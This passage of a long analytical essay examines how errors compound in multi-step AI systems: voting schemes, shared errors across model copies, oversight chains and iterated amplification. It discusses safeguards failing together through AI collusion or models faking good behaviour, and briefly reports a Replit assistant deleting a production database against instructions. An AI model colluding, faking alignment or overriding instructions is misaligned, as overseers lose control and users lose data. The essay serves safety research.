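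Mittal's projections for longer tasks are best ignored. They start from a measured accuracy of 61% per step and give a 42% success rate on an eight-step task, whereas the constant-rate formula gives 2%.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 more realistic tasks, which would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours, and gave partial credit for finished subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason for the difference may be that a task that takes a person longer doesn't always require more decisions from a model. Merging two large files is slow by hand, for example, but a model can do it with one short program.

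All four studies used models that are either open or some way behind the leading closed models of 2026, so the error rates may not apply to the strongest systems.

### Whether a few decisions account for most failures

In the Towers of Hanoi, the running sum and MD5, almost every step has to be right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that ordinary text is different. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a remainder that grammar and the preceding words largely determine. The chance that the whole text is correct is then about

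(1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest. They cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context.

With this division alone, the chance of a correct text still decays exponentially with length, only at a lower rate. Suppose 9% of tokens are key, the model gets 1% of those wrong, and it never errs on the rest. A text of 1,000 tokens is then correct 40% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens only 0.01% of the time.

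The argument therefore also depends on the claim that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the text, n. If k were the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens would have 100 key tokens and be correct 37% of the time. If k eventually stopped growing, the chance of failure would stop growing too.

Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slower growth as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible for a long report that rests on a few judgments, but the 9% figure is a share of the text and doesn't show that this share shrinks as texts get longer. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark.

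If they are right, only the key decisions in a round of amplification are single points of failure. A round of a thousand calls might contain only five such decisions, and the chance of failure would then grow about fivefold per round instead of a thousandfold.

Errors were concentrated in a few decisions in the VAT pilot, where Santos varied how many AI workers shared five tax decisions. Santos traced each of the 219 wrong answers in the main experiment to the first decision that went wrong. The last decision, whether the buyer or the seller must account for the tax, accounted for 127 and the choice of country for 66, together 88% of the failures. The other 26 started with the tax rate, and none started with classifying the goods or checking for exemptions.

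Dividing the work among more workers reduced the errors overall but shifted more of them to the last decision. Each arrangement had 200 runs, five on each of the 40 cases. When one worker made all five decisions, 23 runs first went wrong at the choice of country and 33 at the last decision. With a separate worker for each decision, those numbers were 6 and 39. The last worker had to reconcile the results of the other four, and this step became the main source of error. The differences between arrangements are uncertain, because none of the four main comparisons Santos had planned was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

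In those 39 runs, the other four decisions were all correct. So even if the first four workers had been perfect, about a fifth of the answers would still have been wrong.

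## Experiments with voting, and the problem of shared errors

In the chains described so far, a wrong step usually went uncorrected. Von Neumann's remedy was to vote after every operation. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported that voting after every step works for a language model on a very long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 2²⁰ − 1 moves (a little over a million) without an error.

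### One move per call

MAKER calls the model afresh for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it. For each move, the system does the following:

1. It collects replies from at least three separate calls.
2. It discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
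3. It counts the rest as votes, and treats two replies as the same vote only if they match exactly.
4. It stops once one answer has three more votes than any other, and passes the new position to the next call.

The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Meyerson and colleagues had first measured the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. Small models without reasoning did about as well on single moves as more advanced reasoning models, so the researchers didn't need to pay for the advanced ones. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the open model's host.

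### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Let p be the probability that a single reply is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies give the same answer. The vote ends when one answer leads by k votes.

Any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer contains k more right replies than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout turns it into a win for the wrong answer, with k more wrong replies than right ones. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This holds for every such pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and its probability of winning is

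1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If replies are right 99% of the time, the odds that a single reply is right are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds to 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. That leaves about one expected error in a million moves, so the chance of a perfect run is about one in three. A lead of four would raise that chance to 99%. If replies are right 99.9% of the time, a lead of three makes a perfect run almost certain.

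This rule does much better than a plain majority of three, which picks the wrong answer about 300 times in a million when individual replies are 99% accurate. Both use about three replies per move, but MAKER samples more whenever the first three disagree, which happens rarely enough to add only about 2% to the number of replies.

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of choosing the right move by p/(1 − p), which is 99 in this example, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, a million moves need a lead of four and a trillion need seven. In general, the required lead k has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, as the size of von Neumann's bundles did. In repeated amplification with ten calls per round, one more vote in the lead would allow about two more rounds.

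If p is below one half and the wrong replies agree, the same formula shows that voting will probably choose the wrong answer. Requiring a larger lead makes this more likely.

### Why larger chunks cost so much

One could instead ask for a thousand moves at a time and vote on the whole list. At 99% accuracy per move, only about one list in 23,000 would be entirely correct. The correct list might still win eventually, because each particular wrong list is even rarer, but nearly every reply would match no other and so would not help decide the vote.

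Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost per move grows in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy per move and m is the number of moves per call. At 99% accuracy, a move costs 2.7 times as much in a list of 100 as it does alone, and about 23,000 times as much in a list of 1,000. Longer lists are more practical with more accurate models, because at 99.9% accuracy the factor for 1,000 moves is only 2.7.

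### What the task supplied

Under the prompt's strategy, the player moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise makes the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Every position therefore has exactly one right reply, which makes exact matching possible. Each call needs only the position and the last move, so no plan has to be carried from one call to the next. Because the right replies are easy to compute, Meyerson and colleagues could measure p beforehand and choose k to suit it.

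They acknowledge that this tests execution but not insight, their term for coming up with the plan. Amplification needs both, because someone has to decide how to split each question.

A smaller experiment of theirs is a step towards this. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, along with a rule for combining the results. Others voted on the proposed splits, solved the small problems, or voted on the combined answers. Accuracy rose with the number of votes needed to win, reaching 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. There are many good ways to split a multiplication, so the agents had to judge proposals, as in Christiano's scheme, instead of checking whether they matched. But the final answer is still a single number, and a proposed split is far easier to judge than a plan for a research project.

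### Errors that several copies made

The formula assumes that every move is equally hard and that errors are independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence of independence, because a model that errs about once in a thousand moves would make only about ten errors per pass. Even if a tenth of the errors in one pass recurred in the other, the two passes would show no overlap about a third of the time.

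The overlap in errors appeared in the full run, which was a hundred times larger. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two moves. The number was much higher when the researchers counted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of reply removed some of these double errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, apparently because the model, once confused, kept reasoning in circles. Long replies were so rare that they hardly affected the average error rate, but they tended to occur on the same moves.

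Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the wrong replies the model read one peg from top to bottom. It treated disk 14 as the top disk, when the top disk was actually disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto the peg. The wrong replies all made this move but wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, so exact matching split their votes between two candidates. If MAKER had compared only the moves, the vote would have been closer. Further samples confirmed that the right answer was the most common one, so it hadn't won by chance.

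A single move of this kind can matter more than all the others together. Suppose that on one move out of the million, replies are right only 60% of the time and the wrong ones are all the same. Voting until one answer leads by three then picks the right answer 77% of the time, so the whole run has at most a 77% chance of success. If replies are right 40% of the time, that limit falls to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, so that one unlucky wording doesn't cause the same error in every reply.

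### How shared errors cap the gain

In the earlier example of a policy that fails 1% of the time, a three-way vote left 0.12% instead of 0.03% when a tenth of the failures struck every copy at once. More copies hardly help, because a vote can't remove the 0.1% that they all share:

| Share of failures that strike all copies | Three copies | Five copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030% | 0.001% | 0% |
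| 1% | 0.039% | 0.011% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.5% |

If a fraction c of failures is shared, no vote can make failure more than 1/c times rarer. Voting on the results of earlier votes doesn't get around this limit, since the shared failures pass through every stage. This rules out the best case for reliability amplification, in which each vote reduces a failure probability of ε to roughly ε².

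For long tasks, c must be tiny. If single replies are wrong 0.1% of the time, a 95% chance of a perfect run of a million moves requires that fewer than one in 20,000 of those errors be shared by every copy. The successful run can't show that c was that low, but it gives a rough upper limit. At that error rate, about a thousand of the first votes were wrong, and none of those wrong answers went on to win, so the share of errors that would have won is probably below about 0.3%.

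Shared errors are also harder to notice. The system can ask for more votes or call a person when copies disagree, but if they all make the same mistake, the vote is unanimous and gives no sign of a problem.

### The precedent in ordinary software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical software safe by having separate teams write the same program and having the computer use the answer most versions gave. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions would fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs.

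The individual versions were very reliable, and six of them never failed. But on 1,255 inputs more than one version failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some programmers had made the same mistake in reasoning. In other cases, different mistakes caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

Difficult inputs alone can produce such an overlap. Suppose 1% of questions are hard and a model gets them wrong 10% of the time, while it gets the rest wrong 0.01% of the time. Its average error rate is 0.11%. Squaring that average to predict how often two copies fail together gives a figure about 80 times too low, because nearly all the double failures fall on the hard questions.

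### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Using different models reduces shared errors only if the models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much those mistakes differ in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

They start from a simpler measure called error consistency. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree by chance on 82% of questions, counting both right (81%) and both wrong (1%) as agreement. If c_exp is this expected agreement and c_obs is the agreement actually observed, error consistency is

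(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. If the two models agree on 91% of questions, it is 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if they were independent, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong more than half the time.

Goel and colleagues improve on this by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its top choice. The first change matters for voting because wrong answers do the most damage when models agree on them.

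A study from early 2025 found that the mistakes of leading models become more alike as the models become more capable. This could be because the models learn from much the same data, or because the questions that good models still get wrong are hard for all of them. Either way, the effect on a vote is the same. Assuming that the trend holds for the much stronger models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

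Similarity also affects judges. Christiano's vote depends on good agents recognising a bad proposal, and his scheme would use the same kind of agent to make proposals and to vote on them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 hard exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored only 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A judge that shares a proposer's blind spot will probably approve the proposal, and adding more judges of the same kind won't help.

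Differences between models are useful in training too. When Goel and colleagues trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, the strong model improved more when the two differed more. So a developer who distils each model from a closely related one may miss some chances to correct the new model's errors.

### A calculation that assumes independence

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Lyzr propose a system much like MAKER for business tasks such as checking invoices. The system splits a task into small actions and sends each one to five copies drawn from several model families. It then groups the answers by meaning and takes the largest group, adding copies, up to 13, when the vote is close. They report 3.4 errors per million actions, the rate associated with the well-known manufacturing quality standard Six Sigma, from models that err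 5% of the time.

The figure appears to be a calculation rather than a count of observed errors. According to an appendix, the error rates follow from the binomial formula, which assumes that copies err independently. But the formula gives about one error per million for 13 copies, not 3.4. It also doesn't describe a system that starts with five copies. With independent errors, at least four of the first five are wrong about 30 times in a million, and if those wrong answers agree, the vote isn't close enough to trigger more copies.

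Patel and colleagues do discuss shared errors, and their own theorem undercuts the headline. It treats a share ρ of actions as ones on which all copies succeed or fail together. If single copies fail with probability p and a vote of independent copies fails with probability P, the system fails with probability

(1 − ρ)P + ρp

The paper reports a correlation of 0.08 between models from different families. With p at 5%, the second term of its formula alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The paper still concludes that the design could meet its target with a correlation of about 0.99, but solving the formula for 13 copies gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

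Their correlations are more useful as a rough guide to how much diversity helps, though they don't explain how they measured it. They report 0.42 for repeated calls to one model, 0.18 for calls with more randomness in word choice, and 0.08 for different model families. By the formula, a vote among 13 copies would lower a 5% error rate to 2.1%, 0.9% and 0.4%, respectively. Mixing families helps a great deal, but 0.4% is still a thousand times the target.

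### Independent agents and agents with a coordinator

Most AI agents do less uniform work than moving disks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an "independent" team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a "centralized" team, a coordinator assigns the work over several rounds and checks the results.

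Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These numbers measure the extra computing work that follows from coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from the text the agents produced. But the teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

Failure rates on four of the six sets, worked out from the average scores they report, show how much depends on the task:

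| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 45% | 37% |
| Web research | 68% | 79% | 68% |
| Office tasks | 37% | 44% | 38% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 43% | 83% | 72% |

Independent teams failed more often than centralized ones on all four sets of tasks. That fits the idea that checking limits the spread of errors, but a coordinator also plans the work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. On a fifth set, made up of command-line tasks, the order was reversed. Independent teams scored 2% higher than single agents in relative terms and centralized teams 19% lower, although each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

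The crafting tasks show the harm in dividing work that has no natural parts. A single agent could make a wall in three actions by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work. Team members also shared a fixed number of turns, so some of the teams' extra failures probably came from running short of turns rather than from spreading errors.

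*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple model to limit how often a team with a coordinator can fail. Without checks, by the union bound, a team of n workers fails at most n times as often as one worker. If a coordinator catches each error with probability d, the limit falls to n(1 − d) times the failure rate of one worker. With ten workers, the coordinator has to catch more than 90% of errors before this limit drops below the failure rate of a single worker.

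The paper quotes the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside this theorem, but they can't be the kind of failure ratios the theorem describes. A team can fail 17 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time, and the single agents in the table failed far more often than that. The value of d also depends on the coordinator. A coordinator that runs on the same model as the workers may miss the errors they are most likely to make.

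### Safeguards and evidence that fail together

The same arithmetic applies when developers combine several methods to keep an AI system from doing harm. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, with harm occurring only if all ten fail. If the safeguards fail independently, harm occurs once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, harm occurs in 10% of cases, so nine of the ten add no protection.

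Cases between these extremes are surprisingly close to the bad one. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a condition that defeats all ten safeguards, harm follows about 1% of the time, which is no better than a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate.

Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems colluding or learning to fake good behaviour early in training. They judge that the three techniques easiest to add to current training share nearly all their weaknesses. Six of the seven, including iterated amplification, are vulnerable to models that generalise from their training in dangerous ways.

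In Dung and Mai's table, iterated amplification does unusually well, with only two weaknesses, one of which is its high cost. But their text also says that systems trained this way may be prone to deception and collusion, which contradicts the table. With those added, it has four weaknesses and looks less distinctive. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it can't show how strongly failures are correlated, because two techniques may both be vulnerable to the same condition and still seldom fail in the same instance.

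Meyerson and colleagues suggest that splitting work into tiny steps makes AI safer, because each agent sees little and agents that vote separately have less chance to collude. This is plausible for agents that would need to communicate to cause harm. It is less reassuring if training has given every copy the same harmful disposition, since they could then all vote the same way without communicating.

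Different pieces of evidence about safety can also fail together. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do the research used to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe, and that generation then helps assess the one after it. They argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work and no individual study is wrong, an assessment that combines many studies can be badly overconfident because the studies rest on the same assumptions and methods and come from agents with the same weights and training data.

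Suppose developers start with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous. Five studies each produce a reassuring result that is four times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.01%. But suppose all five depend on the same assumption, such as that a model that behaves honestly in tests also behaves honestly elsewhere. If they therefore amount to a single piece of evidence, the probability falls only to 2.7%, which is more than 200 times higher than if the studies were independent.

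Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, partly because agents can produce far more studies than anyone could check for hidden connections. Training also rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so it may leave the errors they are least likely to catch. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to judge how much the answers depend on each other.

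## Experiments and models that repeat the process over several rounds

Christiano's strongest claim is that enough rounds of naive amplification make failure almost certain, however reliable the weak policy is at first. A direct test would amplify a policy that sometimes fails, distil the result, repeat this several times and measure the failure rate after each round. Hardly anyone has tried this. One experiment from 2018 ran the whole cycle, but with a starting point that couldn't fail. A later project set out to add failures but stopped early. The remaining evidence covers only parts of the process.

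### Five small problems in 2018

The training scheme of Christiano and colleagues has no separate rounds, because the team of an expert and copies of the model improves continuously as the model does. But the process still has levels, because harder questions depend on easier ones.

The levels are easiest to see in one of the five problems. The model gets a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to say where an item ends up when the rule is applied up to 63 times. To get the result of 32 applications, the team asks the model for the result of 16, then asks it to apply the rule 16 more times to that result. Each doubling adds a level, up to five, and requires two correct answers from the level below.

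Errors compounded here. At each level, the team was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down, because the team needed several right answers at once. The model was always less accurate than the team it learned from. If the model had been 99% accurate at the lowest level and nothing had reduced its errors, two calls per level would have made it about 85% accurate at the fifth level, even with perfect distillation. But the model kept training at every level, so its errors at the lowest level could shrink and stop limiting accuracy at higher levels.

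The model still learned to solve all five problems, using about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that splits up questions, depending on the problem.

This success is limited evidence of reliability, because the experiment left out the failures that Christiano's argument is about. The smallest questions went to a lookup that always returned the right answer, and the program that split the questions made no mistakes, so ε in the earlier notation was zero. Only distillation introduced errors, and more training could reduce them.

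Some of the splitting rules also contained checks. To find the first step of a route through a network, the program collected two candidates and discarded any that wasn't next to the starting point. When the answers it received were inconsistent, it could return a question mark instead of a guess.

The problems also had answers that a computer could check, so the researchers could measure accuracy at every level. Accuracy curves reveal common mistakes, but they would look the same if a model gave one harmful answer in a million. Nobody could draw these curves for the tasks that amplification is meant to solve.

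### The Farlamp project

In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn proposed to add the missing failures to the 2018 system. He would make the overseer, the team that produces the training answers, fail some of the time and measure how the overall failure rate changed. He also planned to replace imitation with reinforcement learning and repeat the test. Christiano funded the work, with continued support depending on progress.

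Möhn wanted to know when amplification and distillation raise the failure rate and when they lower it. If training alone removed most of the overseer's failures, developers might not need a separate step of reliability amplification.

Möhn's first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, used a very small model so that he could find mistakes quickly. Its one encouraging result was that the learner became more reliable than its overseer. He warned that the experiments gave few insights and that his own mistakes had made some results useless. He left alignment research in 2020 with the project unfinished.

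His result seems to contradict the 2018 finding that the learner always trails its teacher, but the errors probably had different sources. In 2018 the team erred mainly on questions the model hadn't yet learned to answer, and a learner can't easily overtake a teacher that depends on what the learner knows. An overseer with artificial failures also errs on questions the learner already understands, so the learner can do better than the answers it trains on.

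### When distillation filters out errors

Suppose an overseer answers a question correctly 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of many wrong answers at random. A learner that predicts the overseer perfectly assigns 90% probability to the right answer. It is wrong 10% of the time, like the overseer, if it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, but it is never wrong if it always gives the most probable answer. Choosing the most probable answer works like taking a vote among the training answers, and the learner doesn't need several answers to the same question if it can generalise from answers to similar questions.

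A filter like this could stop failure from building up. If distillation removes the amplified policy's errors and adds new ones at a rate of 1%, the next round starts from 1% again. The filter fails when a wrong answer becomes more common than the right one. If all the wrong answers are the same, this happens once the amplified policy is wrong more than half the time. With ten calls, that means an error rate above 6.7% per call.

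A learner trained by an overseer picks up the overseer's systematic errors. An overseer that always gets the same 1% of questions wrong has the same average error rate as one that errs at random on 1% of its answers. But in the first case, the learner never sees a right answer to those questions, so its training rewards copying the error. Averaging protects reinforcement learning from occasional bad ratings, but not from systematic ones.

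Open-ended tasks cause another problem. Suppose the overseer gives one particular bad plan 1% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 200 good plans. Each good plan then has a probability of about 0.5%, so a learner that always gives the most probable plan gives the bad one every time.

A learner can sometimes ignore even systematic errors. *Weak to strong*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, discusses experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's flawed answers. One explanation is that the strong model already understands the intended task well from earlier training, whereas the weak model's crude rules of thumb are harder for it to learn. But the strong model could also predict its training answers better by learning the weak model's mistakes. Whether it ignores them therefore depends on what it already knows and how closely training makes it fit the answers. Amplification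 offers less protection against such errors if the learner starts with the same misconceptions as the copies that teach it.

### Summarising a book through a tree of calls

Whole books are a more realistic test than permutations. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books too long for them to read in one go. A program cuts each book into an average of about 200 passages. A single model summarises each passage, then summarises groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continues until one summary is left, usually at the third level above the passages. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. These tasks took minutes, whereas reading a whole book took more than 12 hours.

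For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. The whole-book summaries also scored well below the model's work on any of the individual steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to errors that accumulate from level to level.

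In one of their examples, from a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the wider chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model received only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. At the next level it would receive the summary without the original, so it would have little chance to detect the error.

Ratings probably dropped partly because the standard changed. On individual steps, people judged a summary only against the text the model had received, so an accurate summary of a false summary could still score well, whereas the final raters knew the book. Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the original at higher levels as a further check, but their models could not take in enough text, and it would have complicated the work.

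The tree also isn't a case of naive amplification, because one serious error doesn't necessarily spoil the final summary. Each step typically shortens its input five- to tenfold, so many wrong details never reach the top, and those that do may not matter much. If any serious error did spoil the result, a 1% chance of one in each of the tree's roughly 224 calls would spoil about 89% of summaries. Instead, quality declines gradually, and the failure rate depends on how poor a summary must be to count as failed.

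Training at the higher levels helped surprisingly little. Models trained only on the first branch of the tree did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain that decline or rule out a bug. They found that people agreed less about which summary was better when the text being summarised was less coherent, so errors at the bottom of the tree may also weaken the feedback that would correct errors higher up. Further training at the lowest level, however, generally improved ratings one level up.

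Some information was also lost because the lower calls lacked the context to identify it as relevant. In an informal sample of 100 questions about books and films, the summaries contained the answers to 10. When the researchers passed the question down the tree to every call, that number rose to 29.

This experiment shows how quality falls within one tree, with people giving feedback at several levels. Wu and colleagues didn't distil the tree into a model that summarises a whole book directly, so they didn't test what happens when a new tree starts from such a model.

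### A chain of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study another kind of repetition. A trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger system becomes the trusted overseer of one that is stronger still. The process succeeds only if every level does, so with n levels the probability of success is

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

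Each p comes from Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, oversight succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer succeeds 50% of the time when the two ratings are equal, and one time in eleven when its rating is 400 points lower. These ratings measure skill at a particular oversight task, and a system has separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. Both can rise with the system's general ability, which has its own Elo scale. An overseer with less general ability can therefore still be more likely to succeed than to fail if the task favours overseers.

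In the simplest case, one extra point of general ability adds one point to both task ratings. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and let b be the advantage in points that an overseer has over a system of equal general ability. With n equal levels, each overseer is D/n − b points behind, and the formula becomes

P(n) = (1 + 10^((D/n − b)/400))⁻ⁿ

More levels make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. For a total gap of 400 points, the formula gives these success rates:

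| Levels | No advantage | 200 points | 400 points | 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 24% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 25% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 17% | 52% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 6% | 37% | 90% |

If overseers have no advantage, a single large step is best. If their advantage is very large, the best number of levels approaches D · (ln 10)/400, where D is the gap in points. That is 2.3 levels for a gap of 400 points and 11.5 for a gap of 2,000.

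Smaller steps can't make a level perfectly safe. Even with no gap, an overseer with an advantage of 400 points fails 9.1% of the time, and one with an advantage of 800 points fails about 1% of the time. So with a fixed advantage, the probability of success approaches zero as levels are added. This happens much more slowly than in naive amplification, because each level adds one chance of failure instead of multiplying the number of chances.

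If the advantage grew by 100 points at each level instead of staying fixed, each level would fail a little more than half as often as the one before. A chain whose first level failed 1% of the time would then fail at most about 2.3% of the time, however long it was. Repetition makes failure certain only if the failure rate doesn't fall fast enough from one level to the next.

Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four test games between language models. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best number of levels for each game gave success rates of 9.4%, 10.0%, 13.5% and 51.7%. The highest figure is for debate, where an overseer who guesses at random wins half the time, so it is barely better than chance. The low rates mainly reflect how hard it is to bridge such a gap. They aren't evidence that repetition does harm, because a single level was always an option.

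In three of the games, greater general ability helped overseers more than the systems they oversaw, and more levels of oversight were needed as the gap in ability widened. In the fourth game, greater general ability helped the systems evading oversight more. Two levels were best in that game for a certain range of gaps, and one level was best for wide gaps.

The paper also considers a developer who repeats the whole process at regular intervals, where any failure means permanently losing control. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of still being in control drops below half after the seventh attempt.

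All these success rates over several levels are calculations. The games tested one level at a time, and no model that passed became the overseer for another test. The researchers also told the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to.

### Whether failures at different levels are independent

Multiplying the success rates assumes that levels fail independently. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that overseers built on the same kind of model as the systems they monitor can inherit the same biases and fail with them. These shared failures lower each level's success rate. But if the same condition causes failures at several levels, multiplying the rates underestimates the chance that all levels succeed, just as assuming independence overstates the risk in an unchecked chain of calls.

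*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows that multiplying the success rates of individual steps can greatly underestimate how often a whole chain succeeds. It tests AI agents on long sequences of requests to software services, where later steps depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 completed individual steps 94.9% of the time on average, so a chain of 20 independent steps should succeed about 35% of the time. The actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks the final step and the earlier results it depends on but not every intermediate step. The paper attributes the rest to the agents' competence.

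*OrchestraBench* (2026) planted one error in the first stage of sequences of three to seven stages run by Claude models. For errors that the paper calls latent, the average number of later stages affected rose from 0.93 in the shortest sequences to 4.67 in the longest, or by about 0.9 for each extra stage. The paper cautions that the design of the task partly explains this growth. Still, an error that got into the sequence usually stayed there. The experiment measures how far errors spread but not how often they arise, and it includes no distillation.

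None of these studies takes up Farlamp's question, and no later experiment seems to either. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) comes closer in theory. It applies von Neumann's idea of regularly spaced restoring stages to chains of small language models. It argues that a chain of any length can stay reliable if the restoring stage's error rate is lower than the combined error rate of the steps it corrects. After ten steps with a 1% error rate each, a restoring stage that is wrong 2% of the time would meet this condition, but one that is wrong 10% of the time would not. The paper also predicts that one can calculate the best spacing between restoring stages from these error rates, and that chains built this way will work at lengths where a single unchecked run almost always fails.

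## How capability can rise while reliability falls

A policy can fail more often than another and still be worth more. Suppose a weak policy does tasks worth 1 and fails 1% of the time. An amplified policy, built from ten of its decisions, does tasks worth 5 and fails 9.56% of the time. If each failure costs L, the expected value of a task is

- weak policy: 0.99 − 0.01 L
- amplified policy: 0.9044 × 5 − 0.0956 L

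When failures carry no penalty, the amplified policy is worth 4.52 per task and the weak one 0.99. The two are equal when the penalty for a failure is about 41, and above that the weak policy is better.

Now suppose that every further round also multiplies the value of a success by five:

| Rounds | Value of a success | Failure probability | Expected value if failure costs 0 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 50 |
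|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 5 | 9.56% | 4.52 | 3.57 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 25 | 63.4% | 9.15 | 2.81 | −22.5 |
| 3 | 125 | 99.996% | 0.005 | −9.99 | −49.99 |

The best number of rounds is two if failures carry no penalty, one if the penalty is 10, and none if it is 50. A third round is a mistake whatever the penalty, because almost nothing then succeeds. For a catastrophe in Christiano's sense, which no reward can make up for, only the failure probability matters.

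These comparisons assume that several small tasks can't replace the larger one. Five separate tasks done by the weak policy would be worth 4.95 − 0.05 L in total, more than the amplified policy at every L. So unchecked amplification is worthwhile only when the value lies in having the whole result, as with the tasks Christiano had in mind.

Benchmarks usually report the average share of tasks an agent completes, which amounts to setting L to zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that such a score counts a formatting error and the deletion of someone's files as equally bad. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

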